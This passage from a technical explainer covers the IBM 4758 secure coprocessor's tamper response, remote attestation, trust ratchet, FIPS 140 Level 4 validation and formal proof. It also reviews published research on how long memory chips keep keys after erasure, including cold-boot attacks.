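The sensors turn on at the last step of manufacturing and stay on for the life of the card. Dyer and colleagues contrast this with devices that are secure only after a customer's security officer has set them up. Someone could alter such a device in a warehouse or in the post, before it holds any keys to erase. Smith and Weingart feared that a skilled attacker could open, modify and reassemble a card well enough to fool even trained analysts. They also pointed out that the customer unpacking the card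 might be the attacker.

Because the tamper response is already active during shipping, a cold delivery can erase a card that nobody has touched. IBM built a command to revive such cards at the factory, but the factory would need to distinguish an untouched card from one that an adversary had opened and rebuilt. Smith and Weingart call this problem basically unsolvable, because the erased secrets were the only evidence that an adversary could not inspect and copy. As a compromise, they designed the process so that a revived card would lose its certificate and need a new one marking it as revived. IBM's support team decided not to offer revival at all, so a card erased by a false alarm cannot be used again.

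### The factory key and the remote check

Each card can prove remotely that it is genuine. In the final step at the factory, the card uses its random-number generator to create a public-private key pair inside its package. It stores the private key in the battery-backed memory and sends out the public key. IBM's factory signs a certificate that ties the public key to a card of that type and returns it to the card. IBM keeps no copy of the private key, so nobody can steal a card's identity from IBM's files. The factory then turns off what IBM calls the factory sticky bit, a flag that nothing can turn back on, after which the card rejects the command that creates its first certified key.

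Smith (2000), in *Verifying Type and Configuration of an IBM 4758 Device*, explains how a remote party uses the key:

1. The remote party picks a fresh random number and sends it to the card as the card starts up.
2. The card returns a signed record containing that number, the card's type, and the names and owners of the programs installed on it.
3. The remote party checks the signature with the card's public key. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old answer.
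4. The remote party follows the certificates from the card's key to IBM's key for that type of card, and from there to a single IBM root key.

The card's type matters because IBM sold the same coprocessor with different levels of protection. Model 1 had Level 4 physical security and Model 13 had Level 3. IBM also made a version for one customer with "NO TAMPER DETECTION" in the card's description field. A remote party who checked only that the card was a 4758 could trust one that had no tamper detection.

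Smith argues that tampering erases the private key, so a valid signature must come from an untampered card. This attestation is only as reliable as the sensors, because an intruder who copied the key without tripping one could answer the query from any computer.

The remote party also has to trust the manufacturer, which could certify fake cards. Smith and Weingart suggest that a suspicious customer buy several cards, cut some open to check the circuits and the software, and have the others generate new keys after delivery. Each card uses its old private key to sign a certificate for its new public key, then deletes the old private key. The customer can then be more confident that the new private key never existed outside the card.

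Even a correct answer from a genuine card can mislead. Smith asks designers to consider whether someone could swap the card overnight, or alter the host computer to send its work elsewhere. The original 4758 answered the query only while starting up, so a program could not prove anything about itself once it was running. Model 2 gave each program its own certified key. Smith argues in *Outbound Authentication for Programmable Secure Coprocessors* that programs need such keys to participate fully in cryptographic protocols.

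### Four software layers and a ratchet

The card's software has four layers. Layer 0 is a small start-up program in read-only memory, so nobody can change it. Layer 1, in flash, checks and installs the other software, and IBM can update it. Layer 2 is the operating system, and layer 3 is the application, such as IBM's banking program. Layers 2 and 3 can belong to different companies that do not have to trust each other.

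The designers assumed that any rewritable software might behave as badly as possible. Suppose someone finds a flaw in the operating system that gives any program full control of the processor. IBM releases a fix, and each card that installs it returns a signed receipt. If a rogue program could already have read the card's private key, it could also have forged the receipt, so the receipt would not prove that the card had installed the fix.

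The card therefore uses a separate microcontroller, between the processor and the memory, to decide which areas of memory the processor may use. Smith and Weingart rejected two ways for the microcontroller to recognise trustworthy code. The first was for trusted code to give it a password, which rogue code might find. The second was for it to watch which instructions the processor was fetching, but it would struggle to tell whether trusted code was running normally or had been called by an untrusted program.

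The 4758's designers made access to secrets depend on how far the card has booted. A reset makes the processor start from a fixed address in the read-only memory, so trusted code always runs first. The microcontroller keeps a number, the trust ratchet, which a reset sets to 0. Each layer raises the number before handing control to the next, and no software can lower it. Each layer's secrets are in a numbered page of the battery-backed memory, and page 1, which holds the card's private key, is open only while the ratchet is at 0 or 1. The operating system starts at 2, so if a rogue program takes over the processor then and tries to access page 1, the microcontroller blocks it. The program can force a reset, which returns the ratchet to 0, but the reset also restarts the processor from the read-only memory, so the rogue program is no longer running.

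The same lock protects the software. Once the ratchet has passed 1, the processor can read the programs in flash but cannot overwrite them. New software has to go through the start-up code, which checks the owner's signature. An application's owner can also decide in advance whether to accept changes to the layers beneath it always, never, or only with the owner's signature. If a layer changes without that consent, the card erases the application's secrets, so even IBM cannot replace the operating system under a bank's program without the bank's consent and then read the bank's keys.

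These rules suit formal proof far better than the membrane does, because the ratchet has only a few values and a few ways to change. IBM's team used a computer to check a formal model of the system's behaviour. But Smith and Weingart point out that an attacker could bypass the software defences by opening the card and replacing its flash chips, and they assume that the tamper response would prevent this. Any proof about the locks therefore assumes that the membrane and sensors work.

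The locks also don't protect against flaws inside an application, such as those Anderson and Bond found in the banking program, which had legitimate access to the keys it used.

Dyer and colleagues criticized parts of their own design. They had frozen the hardware before finishing the security software, so the number of locks and the memory areas they covered were partly guesses. The required tests of the random-number generator added more than 20 seconds to each startup, and the choices about trust seemed to go beyond what customers needed.

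### The 4764 and later models

In 2000 IBM introduced Model 2, which had a faster processor and better encryption circuits, and Model 23, the same coprocessor with Level 3 physical security. The 4764 followed in 2003. IBM (2007) lists it at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the next version of the standard. It had a 266 MHz PowerPC processor and ran Linux in layer 2, but it kept the four software layers, the ratchet and the crowbarred memory.

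When a sensor tripped, the 4764 cleared more than its battery-backed memory. Special-purpose code wiped the data buffers in its communications chip, and its main working memory lost its contents within a few milliseconds of losing power. The 4764 also detected when someone pulled it out of its slot, but it only recorded the event and left the decision about erasure to the software, since an engineer may have a good reason to move a card. Owners who did not want their secrets to leave the building when a card went for repair could erase them by cutting an external wire.

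IBM's claims became slightly more cautious. In 1998, IBM said the 4758 was intended to keep its secrets "despite any foreseeable physical or logical attack". For the 4764, IBM changed "any" to "most".

IBM continued the line with the 4765, 4767 and 4769. In the 2020 edition of *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson wrote that the 4765 was not much different from the 4758, apart from fixes for some of the bugs his group had reported.

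## What the first Level 4 certificate tested and what it proved

A bank can't easily check for itself whether a secure coprocessor erases its keys, because a successful test ruins the card, so it needs a laboratory to do the testing. IBM's researchers wanted an independent check of the 4758, and they chose the US standard FIPS 140-1 because people who discussed secure hardware usually cited it. They aimed for Level 4 because they thought the lower levels gave too little assurance for many of the uses they intended. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe how the 4758 reached Level 4 and call the effort partly an experiment to find out how much work the level takes.

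FIPS 140 is a written standard, and NIST and Canada's Communications Security Establishment jointly run a programme that tests products against it. An independent laboratory runs tests derived from the standard, and the two governments review the results. A "validated" product has passed both the tests and the review, but any maker can call its product "FIPS 140-1 compliant" without anyone checking.

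### What each level asks

| Level | Physical security | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Some assurance about the design |
| 2 | Basic, such as seals that show tampering | Basic, with some limits on how the module handles secrets |
| 3 | Substantial in intention, though filling the module with potting may be enough | Substantial documentation and review, with tighter limits on secrets |
| 4 | Detects and responds to virtually any penetration, and withstands whatever the laboratory tries | A formal mathematical model and a proof of security within it |

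A module's overall level is the lowest level it earns on any criterion.

Level 4 also covers heat, cold and abnormal voltage. The maker can either add environmental failure protection circuits, as IBM did for the 4758, or leave them out and show through exhaustive environmental failure testing that the module keeps its secrets even outside its normal operating range.

Smith and colleagues considered exhaustive testing infeasible for the 4758, and probably impractical for any device with more than one complex component. To illustrate with invented numbers, testing a chip with one supply voltage at every combination of 20 temperatures and 20 voltages takes 400 tests. A device with five separate supply voltages, each tested at 20 settings and at 20 temperatures, needs 20^6, or 64 million, which would take about two years at one second per test. Those tests would cover only steady conditions,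 and sudden changes, such as a voltage drop while the chip is cold, would need more.

The circuits greatly reduce the laboratory's work, because it has to check only that they trip at the edges of the range and that the device behaves properly inside it. Smith and colleagues write that IBM had to test this design thoroughly and prove it to the laboratory's satisfaction. "Prove" here means persuading the evaluators, since the formal proof that Level 4 requires covered the software.

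### Negotiating the size of a hole

The physical tests at Level 4 had no fixed list of attacks. IBM tried to anticipate as many as it could, knowing that the laboratory would try as many as it could. As Smith and colleagues put it, the device had to be "basically impenetrable".

A laboratory's failed attacks provide only limited evidence that a card will resist tampering. Suppose the laboratory drills into 30 cards and every card detects the drill. If each attempt had the same 10 per cent chance of going undetected, 30 detections in a row would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the laboratory can be fairly confident that the chance is lower than 10 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, the laboratory would have to drill about 3,000 cards. Even then, the result would apply only to that kind of drilling, and a real attacker would look for the method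 most likely to succeed, which might be one the laboratory never tried.

The requirement itself was also a problem. Under FIPS 140-1, a Level 4 module had to detect any physical penetration. Taken literally, that includes a needle thin enough to pass between the conductors of a membrane like the 4758's. Smith and colleagues write that the rule "has proven to be impractical to assure and test". Their hardest problem was to quantify the largest hole someone could make in the package without setting off the alarm.

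IBM, the laboratory and NIST negotiated a specification based on the state of the art in penetration technology, so that the test would cover the holes an attacker could actually make. Smith and colleagues do not publish the hole size.

The Level 4 physical test therefore assumed a particular attack class, even though the standard's wording was universal. The evaluators had to limit the attacks they considered before they could run any test, just as a designer must before trying to prove anything. That limit depends on the tools available when they set it. If toolmakers later produce a drill half as wide, attackers can make narrower holes, but the certificate stays the same.

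Smith and colleagues wanted the next edition of the standard to state a fixed maximum and any special conditions, such as whether the drill or probe conducts electricity, since a ceramic drill cannot trip the alarm by causing a short circuit. A customer could then compare the limit with the tools a thief might own.

They also thought that Level 3 was too weak and that Level 4 might be too difficult and expensive for applications of modest value. They proposed a "Level 3½" with the same kind of tamper-detecting envelope but a looser limit on hole size, about 10 to 100 times what Level 4 allows. If Level 4 allowed holes up to 0.2 millimetres wide (an invented figure), the Level 3½ limit would fall between 2 millimetres and 2 centimetres. That would stop someone with a household drill but not a laboratory with fine tools.

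Smith and colleagues found that developing the manufacturing process for the package was at least as complex as designing the barrier. The laboratory's results apply to a customer's card only if the factory made it like the ones the laboratory attacked. If the membrane's conductors were slightly further apart than the design allows, a drill could pass through undetected.

### State machines and invariants

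The software side of the validation started with a finite state machine, a description of a system as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. IBM describes each of the 4758's upper software layers this way. A layer can be unowned, owned but unreliable, reliable but unable to run, or able to run. One command gives an unowned layer to an owner, and another installs the owner's program. Hardware failures can move a layer back to a lower state, and an owner can surrender the layer.

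The laboratory wanted these machines as annotated flowcharts that would help its evaluators follow the source code and check that the code complied with the security policy. IBM often had to add structure that served one of these purposes but seemed irrelevant to the other.

IBM's team had continual difficulty explaining to others how complex the verification was, partly because the word "state" had two meanings. In the FIPS process, a state is a portion of the software that is running. To researchers who verify software, it is the complete configuration of the system, including everything in its memory. Smith and colleagues point out that a machine with 100 states in the FIPS sense might have 100 possible configurations, or 2^100 (about 10^30, too many to check one at a time), or more.

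A proof gets around this with invariants, statements that remain true whatever the system does. To prove an invariant, one shows that it is true when the device starts and that no single event can make it false. It must then be true after any sequence of events, however long.

The trust ratchet is a small example. The processor can access the card's private key only when the ratchet is at 0 or 1, and the invariant is that the ratchet is at 2 or higher whenever the operating system is running.

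1. When the card starts, the start-up code is running and the operating system is not, so the invariant holds.
2. A reset puts the ratchet back to 0, but it also restarts the processor in the start-up code, so the operating system is no longer running.
3. Any program can raise the ratchet, which cannot take it below 2.
4. When the start-up code hands control to the operating system, it raises the ratchet to 2 first.

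No other event changes the ratchet or starts the operating system, so even a malicious operating system can never reach the private key.

Step 4 depends on the start-up code doing what its designers intended, and IBM can replace part of that code. Smith and Austel (1998) explain in *Trusting Trusted Hardware* that this can make the full proof circular. To show that only authorised commands change the software, one must first show that nobody has made an unauthorised change to the code that checks the commands. They prove the two claims together, so that each claim about a later configuration relies only on what they have already shown about earlier ones. A customer who wants to trust the card from now on therefore has to trust the loading code in it today.

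### The model of the card

Smith and Austel set out the model while the proof was still in progress. Each configuration records the status, owner, program and secrets of every software layer, whether anyone has tampered with the card, and which hardware has failed. Four kinds of event can change it: commands, hardware failures, tampering, and normal program execution. A configuration is valid if some sequence of these events can produce it from the card's state when it leaves the factory.

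They then stated five goals in terms of the model:

- **Control of software:** only a layer's owner, or a designated superior, can load software into that layer.
- **Access to secrets:** a layer's secrets are available only to software that its owner trusts, on an untampered card.
- **Authenticated execution:** a distant party can tell a message from a particular program on an untampered card from a message that a clever adversary has made up.
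- **Recoverability:** if one layer goes bad while those beneath it are good, their owners can repair it and confirm that the repair has happened.
- **Fault tolerance:** the other goals still hold if something interrupts the card at any point.

The formal version of the second goal applies, for example, to a bank whose program is in the top layer and has stored secrets there. It covers the card from when the secrets are stored until the first configuration in which someone has tampered with the card, a layer at or beneath the bank's program cannot run, or the software has changed to something the bank does not trust. The secrets must be gone in that configuration. In every earlier configuration, only the bank's program and the layers beneath it must have been able to reach the secrets directly.

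Smith and Austel also examined whether the card needed all its mechanisms by working out what would happen without each one. For example, if every software update erased all the battery-backed memory, it would be easier to guarantee control over access to secrets. But after an update, the card could no longer prove that it was the same untampered card, and its owner would have to trust whoever installed the update.

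### How the model treats tampering

The model treats tampering as a single event that destroys the contents of the battery-backed memory. It does not include the membrane, the sensors or a clock. Smith and Austel write that their analysis "simply assumes that the physical tamper response works".

That one event assumes the whole three-part claim. If an intruder reaches the memory through a hole that the membrane does not detect, no event in the model matches what happened, so the theorem does not apply to that card. Evidence about such an intruder has to come from the laboratory's physical tests.

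Even with this assumption, tampering was hard to describe. The obvious definition of a tampered card is one that no longer has its secrets, but Smith and Austel found three problems with it:

- A flaw in the operating system might have let someone copy the secrets off the card before the tampering, and the intruder could put them back afterwards.
- An intruder could load the secrets of another card into this one.
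- A malicious command could trick the card into treating its secrets as new software and copying them into flash memory, which the tamper response does not erase.

They therefore made the model record whether tampering had ever happened, separately from whether the secrets were present. This record exists only in the model. The physical card doesn't need one, because an intruder could change it.

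Tampering also undermines almost every other theorem, because the proofs depend on which events the hardware allows, and an intruder can change the hardware. The ratchet argument fails, for instance, if someone runs a wire directly to the memory chip. Smith and Austel therefore had to add "the device is untampered" as a condition to many properties that seemed unrelated to physical security.

The proof is still useful for understanding tamper response. Erasure can happen at any moment, including halfway through a command, so Smith and colleagues had to show that the card's security rules would hold through erasure, power cuts and flash memory failures. They had to add all these events explicitly to their state machine model of the software.

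Timing made the invariants more complicated than IBM had expected. The card can store a spare copy of its loading code but not of the operating system, so when an owner updates the operating system, the card has to erase the old one before it writes the new one. If the power fails in between, the card has no complete operating system, so the statement "every layer is always intact" is false. IBM could instead prove that the start-up code puts the card into a safe condition before anyone, including a hostile program on the card, can notice the problem.

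The formal work did not cover badly formed commands. For example, an authorised owner might send a genuine command that contains a negative length, and carelessly written code might then read or write the wrong part of memory. Smith and Austel found their model too abstract to express such mistakes, so they used a separate, systematic analysis of the code.

### The proof in ACL2

Level 4 did not require a computer to check the proof, so IBM's team could have proved the invariants on paper. Smith and colleagues later thought this would have been much easier. But people had designed the system by hand, and it already looked correct to them, so the team worried that a human proof would overlook any flaws the designers had missed.

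The team considered using a model checker or a theorem prover. A model checker searches the configurations that a system can reach and reports any that break the rule. Model checkers are more useful for debugging because these counterexamples show what went wrong. A theorem prover produces a formal proof that another program or person can check. The team was fairly confident that the design was sound, and thought a checkable proof gave more assurance than a search that found no violations.

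They chose ACL2, a theorem prover for systems described in a form of the programming language Lisp. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp (ACL2)* lists the 4758 among its uses, along with the floating-point hardware of AMD's Athlon processor and a chip that runs Java programs directly.

The team planned to go once from the state machine to a mathematical model, then to the invariants and finally to the proof, but they repeated the sequence many times. The step from the state machine to the model was so hard to manage that they reworked both until they matched almost one for one.

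That matching matters because ACL2 checks only that the theorem follows from the model. People have to judge whether the model matches the state machine, whether the state machine matches the source code, and whether the invariants express what customers mean by "secure". A model that is nearly a copy of the state machine makes the first judgement less prone to error but also lengthens the proof.

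Nobody had met this requirement before, so the work was new to the laboratory and NIST as well. IBM's full documentation for the validation came to nearly 1,000 pages. Smith and colleagues write that the formal part of the software work alone exceeded two doctoral theses in length and complexity. They also lost about a month to avoidable rounds of testing on the encryption algorithms, and failed one round because of typographic errors in the data format.

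The verification succeeded. The only surprise they report in the code is that it contained many unnecessary tests for conditions that the proof showed could not arise. They do not mention finding a security flaw, which fits their confidence in the design but could also mean that the remaining flaws were of a kind the model could not express, such as the badly formed commands.

At Level 4, FIPS 140-1 required that the card's hardware survive open-ended attacks and that its software come with a proof. It did not require a formal proof about the hardware or attacks on the software. Smith and colleagues suggested that the highest level of the next edition might also require a team of attackers to try to break the software. IBM's penetration testers had worked with the designers throughout, and IBM submitted an analysis of the software's resistance to such attacks, although the standard did not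 require one.

### What a certificate number covers

NIST's *Certificate #35*, dated 25 November 1998, rates the 4758 at Level 4 overall. Its title limits it to "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", which are the start-up code and the code that loads and checks other software. IBM writes in the certificate's security policy that the card needs an operating system "in order to actually do something". The certificate therefore covers a card that can receive software, check who signed it and start it running.

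Customers who wanted a validated card that did useful work also needed the upper layers validated. NIST's *Certificate #121* (2000) covers the same card with IBM's operating system, CP/Q++, in layer 2. It lists Level 4 for physical security and self-tests, but Level 3 overall.

| Certificate | What it covers | Physical security | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Model 1 with layers 0 and 1 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
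| 81 | Model 13 with layers 0 and 1 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| 121 | Model 1 with layers 0 to 2 | Level 4 | Level 3 |

Certificates 81 and 121 have the same overall level for different reasons. Model 13 has a weaker barrier, while Model 1 with its operating system keeps the strong barrier but has less assurance for its software. Model 1 is the better choice for someone worried about drilling, but the overall level doesn't show this.

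The ACL2 proof covered the code beneath the 4758's operating system, and Certificate 121 shows that the operating system itself did not earn Level 4 for its software. Describing the operating system as formally verified therefore overstates what was proved. Neither certificate covers the applications in layer 3, including IBM's banking program.

IBM's 2007 policy for the 4764 is clearer about what customers could rely on, though it still leaves out layers 2 and 3. According to IBM, if someone uses a private key that the loading code has certified as belonging to a particular application on an untampered card, then either that party is the application on that card or the application has given its key away. The validation does not establish which. Even if every theorem about the layers beneath holds, a flaw could make the application leak its key.

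A certificate can also cover hardware that changes over the years. Certificate 661 applies to four versions of the 4764, including one from 2005 with altered potting, which is part of the tamper defence, and another from 2006 with almost no lead or mercury. FIPS 140 lets a maker who modifies a validated product avoid repeating the tests that the change does not affect, but somebody has to judge which tests a change in potting affects.

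The standard also barely addressed where a card had been before it reached its user. Smith and colleagues asked how an officer who opens a box from the factory can know that the module inside is untampered. They proposed that makers classify places as trusted or untrusted, and document that the protection switches on before a module leaves a trusted place and stays on until it returns. IBM covered this in its submission, although FIPS 140-1 did not require it.

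### FIPS 140-3 and the retirement of older certificates

FIPS 140 is now in its third edition, FIPS 140-3, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. According to the consulting firm Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-3 has been the only edition open to new submissions since September 2021. The firm says the new edition keeps the four levels and adds laboratory testing against non-invasive attacks for modules at the higher levels.

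In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the package closed and takes measurements from outside. Power analysis, for example, recovers a key from small changes in the current a chip draws while using that key. The membrane stays intact, so the tamper sensors have nothing to detect. Researchers had made the method public by 1998, and Smith and colleagues asked for the next edition of the standard either to set clear rules on it or to declare it out of scope. That edition, FIPS 140-2, did not require such tests. IBM rates the 4764 at Level 4 overall, although its table of levels for each area of the standard marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable.

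A Level 4 certificate under any edition is also weak evidence that a computer has checked a proof. FIPS 140-1 accepted proofs by hand, and IBM chose to use ACL2. Anyone relying on a formal proof about a newer module needs to ask the maker what the model contains, what it assumes and who has checked it. The maker may not answer fully, because makers commonly split their security policies into a public part and a proprietary one.

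Certificate 35 is now on NIST's historical list because NIST has retired all FIPS 140-1 certificates. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last active day for FIPS 140-2 modules, whose certificates would then move to the same list. Jeremy Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, explains that a historical module keeps working but that US federal agencies should not include it in new purchases. The date applies at every level, so even a FIPS 140-2 module with a Level 4 barrier that nobody has broken loses its active status.

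### Scoring the attacker's effort

In Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators instead estimate how much effort a physical attack needs, which they call its attack potential. They assign points for how much time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the design and access to the device the attack requires. The total shows how capable an attacker has to be, and the maker chooses in advance what level of attacker the product should withstand.

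Suppose an evaluator finds two ways into a security module (the points here are invented). The first requires several experts (8 points), three months (10) and specially built probes (7), totaling 25. The second requires one proficient engineer (3), two weeks (2) and equipment that any electronics laboratory owns (0), totaling 5. The module's resistance is 5, because an attacker can choose the easier way. If the maker blocks the second attack, the resistance rises to 25, unless someone finds another attack with a lower score.

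Under this scheme, a product can pass even though the evaluators know how to break into it, as long as the attack scores above the target, whereas a Level 4 module under FIPS 140-1 had to withstand every attack that the laboratory tried. The scores are more useful to a buyer, since a bank can compare the effort of an attack, such as three months of work by several experts, with the value of the keys. Smart-card evaluators also score inventing an attack separately from repeating it, which matters when one expert can write instructions that hundreds of thieves can follow.

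The scores depend on the evaluators' judgement and cover only the attacks the evaluators think of. They also fall over time, as anyone can order equipment that once had to be specially built and secret knowledge appears in published papers.

Point scores are also difficult to use in a proof. "Every attack rated below 25 points will trip a sensor" is a clear promise to a customer, but a mathematical model of a membrane has no variables for an attacker's salary or experience. To prove the promise, someone would first have to list the physical actions possible in such attacks, with the width, speed and material of each tool. IBM, its laboratory and NIST had to do a small part of that work when they negotiated the size of the hole.

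## Whether an erased key is really gone

IBM's formal model of the 4758 treated erasure as one event that empties the battery-backed memory. A real memory chip takes anywhere from a few milliseconds to several hours to lose its contents, depending on the chip and its temperature. It can also keep a faint physical trace of a value it held for a long time. The third part of the three-part claim depends on how large these two effects are.

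### Why static RAM keeps its contents without power

A static RAM cell stores a bit in two small circuits called inverters, each of which keeps the other's output fixed. When the left inverter's output is at a high voltage, it forces the right inverter's output low, which keeps the left one high. The power supply replaces any charge that leaks away.

When a memory cell loses power, its high side drains through transistors that are off but still leak slightly. If power returns while that side is still clearly higher than the other, the cell goes back to its old value. If power returns later, small manufacturing differences between the transistors determine the value, so most cells start up the same way each time.

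Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, derive how long the data lasts:

retention time ∝ C × V × exp(qVth / ηkT)

Here C is the charge that the high side stores per volt, V is the supply voltage and T is the absolute temperature. Vth is the threshold voltage, at which the transistors turn on, η depends on their shape and material, and q and k are physical constants. Cold lengthens retention because fewer electrons have enough thermal energy to cross a transistor that is off. The exponential also makes retention very sensitive to small manufacturing differences. If η is 1.5, a threshold voltage 0.05 volts higher makes the data last nearly four times as long at room temperature.

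### Retention times in static RAM

The −20 °C threshold for cold alarms dates from the memory chips of the 1980s. To see whether it still made sense, Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested eight chips made between 1987 and 2000. He filled each chip with zeros or ones, cut the power, waited, restored the power and counted the bits that had survived. He did this once with the chip's supply pin connected to ground and once with the pin connected to nothing. These are five of his results at room temperature:

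| Chip | Current when idle | Retention, pin grounded | Retention, pin disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, 1989 | 1 nA | 3,519 ms | 13,100 ms |
| Dallas, 1999 | 2 nA | 2,316 ms | 12,200 ms |
| Samsung, 2000 | 9 nA | 1,366 ms | 4,611 ms |
| Hyundai HY62256, 1998 | 384 nA | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| NEC D4364C-15, 1987 | 1,697 nA | 12 ms | 37 ms |

Chips that drew less current generally kept their data longer, since a cell that leaks little also drains slowly. A chip chosen to save the battery in a battery-backed key memory is therefore likely to hold the key longest after a break-in. However, the NEC chip draws only 1.7 microamps, so it would run for decades on the 1,000 milliamp-hour battery of the earlier example.

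Some of the chips had to be cooled to −50 °C before they kept 80 per cent of their data for a minute. Skorobogatov writes that others did so at room temperature, although the longest room-temperature time in his table is 13.1 seconds. His summary in *Hardware Security* gives the longest retention as up to 10 hours. An alarm at −20 °C would not have been enough for several of these chips because they kept data for dangerously long at higher temperatures.

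Newer devices can also keep data after their power is cut. In *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory*, Skorobogatov (2018) measured how long the memory in microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip) retains data. A Motorola model kept its data for about half a second at room temperature and for minutes at −30 °C. The same cooling extended retention in a Texas Instruments model from about 8 milliseconds to seconds. Retention times for chips from the same batch could differ by more than the average difference between models.

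Hoque and colleagues tested a later Texas Instruments microcontroller by storing a small picture of Einstein in its memory. At room temperature, the picture began to degrade about 14 milliseconds after power was cut and was gone after 45. At −25 °C it survived 600 milliseconds without significant damage. They also compared three separate memory chips with features of 250, 150 and 90 nanometres, and the data faded fastest in the 90-nanometre chip because smaller transistors leak more. That trend helps defenders, but the most advanced chips have much smaller features, so their retention has to be measured separately.

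An attacker may be able to keep the memory powered instead of relying on its contents to fade slowly. Modern chips often supply power to their parts separately, and the Volt Boot attack in *SRAM Has No Chill* (Mahmod and Hicks, 2022) uses this to preserve on-chip memory, without cooling, while the rest of the chip loses power. A tamper response that grounds the main supply but leaves the memory's own supply connected would be vulnerable to the same attack.

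### How much of the key has to disappear

An attacker can recover a key even if some of its bits come back wrong. If 115 of 128 bits are correct, about 90 per cent, and the attacker doesn't know which 13 are wrong, there are about 2 × 10^17 possible keys to try. Skorobogatov calculates that 10,000 computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need six hours to try them all. With 25 wrong bits there are about 2.5 × 10^26 possibilities, which would take the same computers roughly 800,000 years. He therefore wanted at least 20 per cent of the cells to lose their data before anyone could restore the power.

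That threshold is too low if the attacker can work out which bits are unreliable. In the tests by Hoque and colleagues, individual cells kept their data for between 12 and just over 30 milliseconds, and a repeat six months later gave nearly the same time for each cell. An attacker who holds the chip could run similar tests on it and learn which cells fade first. If the attacker knows which 25 bits are doubtful, only 2^25 combinations remain, about 34 million, and one of those computers could try them all in a thirtieth of a second. Even if half of the 128 bits were lost, the 10,000 computers would need only about three weeks.

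### Dynamic RAM and the cold-boot attack

Dynamic RAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell at intervals measured in milliseconds. Data can last longer than that without a refresh, because the maker's refresh time is the period for which data will survive very reliably. The designer of a tamper response needs to know how long it takes until the data is certain to have gone. According to Skorobogatov's 2018 paper, chip makers do not publish information about remanence, the persistence of data after power is removed.

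Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, in *Lest We Remember* (2008), stored random patterns in the memory of six computers made between 1999 and 2007 and measured how the data decayed once the memory was no longer refreshed. At normal operating temperatures, the fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35. They then cooled the memory modules of four of the machines to about −50 °C by spraying them with upside-down cans of compressed-air duster. In a 2006 laptop, the data had completely decayed after 40 seconds when warm, but only 0.025 per cent of the bits were wrong after 40 seconds when cold. A module from the 1999 machine had 0.17 per cent of its bits wrong after an hour out of the computer in liquid nitrogen.

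These times are long enough for an attacker to move a memory module into another computer and copy its contents. Halderman and colleagues used such attacks to defeat disk encryption products including BitLocker and FileVault.

Halderman and colleagues also showed that a key in use is easier to repair than a key stored alone. AES, the standard cipher, expands a 128-bit key into a longer list of values, which programs usually keep in memory for speed. The values constrain one another, so the list works like an error-correcting code. With 10 per cent of the bits decayed, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key in a few seconds, compared with six hours on 10,000 computers in Skorobogatov's example.

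A secure coprocessor therefore has to clear its working memory as well as its key memory. IBM stated that the 4764's main memory lost its contents within a few milliseconds. If that memory was ordinary dynamic RAM, the claim would need to be checked by measurement, because none of these six computers lost its memory contents nearly that fast.

### Imprints left by long storage

Cutting the power removes the charge that represents a bit, but long use can alter the transistors themselves. Gutmann (2001), in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices*, explains that fast-moving electrons sometimes get trapped in the thin insulating layer beside a transistor's channel, changing the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Reading or writing a 1 stresses different transistors from reading or writing a 0, so the wear can indicate which value the cell held. An attacker could look for this wear by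 timing each cell's response or placing microscopic probes on its transistors.

Gutmann cites tests on static RAM in which such changes became measurable after 100 to 500 seconds of stress. The cells' read times returned to normal after about an hour and a half at 75 °C, three days at 50 °C, nearly two months at 20 °C and three years at 0 °C. Someone who has stolen an erased device could therefore slow this recovery by keeping it in a refrigerator until they had the equipment to examine it.

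The effect has exposed real keys. In one case that Gutmann reports, the master keys of a security module that processed PINs were still almost intact in its memory when it powered up. They were DES keys, and their parity bits (check digits) helped to recover the missing parts. Such "burn-in" was common in 1980s memory chips. Gutmann thinks newer chips are less likely to show it so plainly, so an attacker would need more sensitive measurements.

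Wires can also wear, because a strong current gradually pushes metal atoms along a conductor. A chip that uses the same private key repeatedly may send the same bits down the same wires trillions of times a day. Gutmann warns, based on research into chip reliability, that the resulting damage could reveal the key long after every memory cell has been erased, and that no electrical method could undo it quickly.

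### Ways to make erasure faster and more complete

To prevent imprints, Gutmann suggests having software invert every bit of the key once a minute and record in a separate flag whether the key is currently inverted. Over a day, each cell holds a 0 for about as long as it holds a 1. The software must lock the key while inverting or using it, so that no program reads a partly inverted key. Moving the key to a new location and overwriting the old one is simpler. Both methods need a running processor, so a card on a shelf would need a dedicated circuit powered by its battery.

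A designer can also spread the key over many cells, for example by storing each key bit as 16 random-looking cells and setting the bit to 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong when the attacker reads it, the recovered bit is wrong about 49 per cent of the time, which is almost as bad as guessing. Even an attacker who knows exactly which cells have faded is missing at least one cell for about four-fifths of the key's bits. But at the 0.17 per cent error rate that Halderman's team measured after cooling memory with liquid nitrogen, only about three bits of a 128-bit key would be wrong. Using 1,000 cells per bit would raise the chance of error in each recovered bit back to about 48 per cent, but one key would then take up 16 kilobytes of memory.

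Temperature alarms limit how cold an attacker can make the memory before erasure starts, so their threshold should be based on tests of the chip in the device, not on the old −20 °C rule. Grounding the supply, as the 4758 does, shortened data retention by a factor of two to five in Skorobogatov's 2002 tests, but erasure still took time because the cells had to drain through their own transistors after the supply line had emptied.

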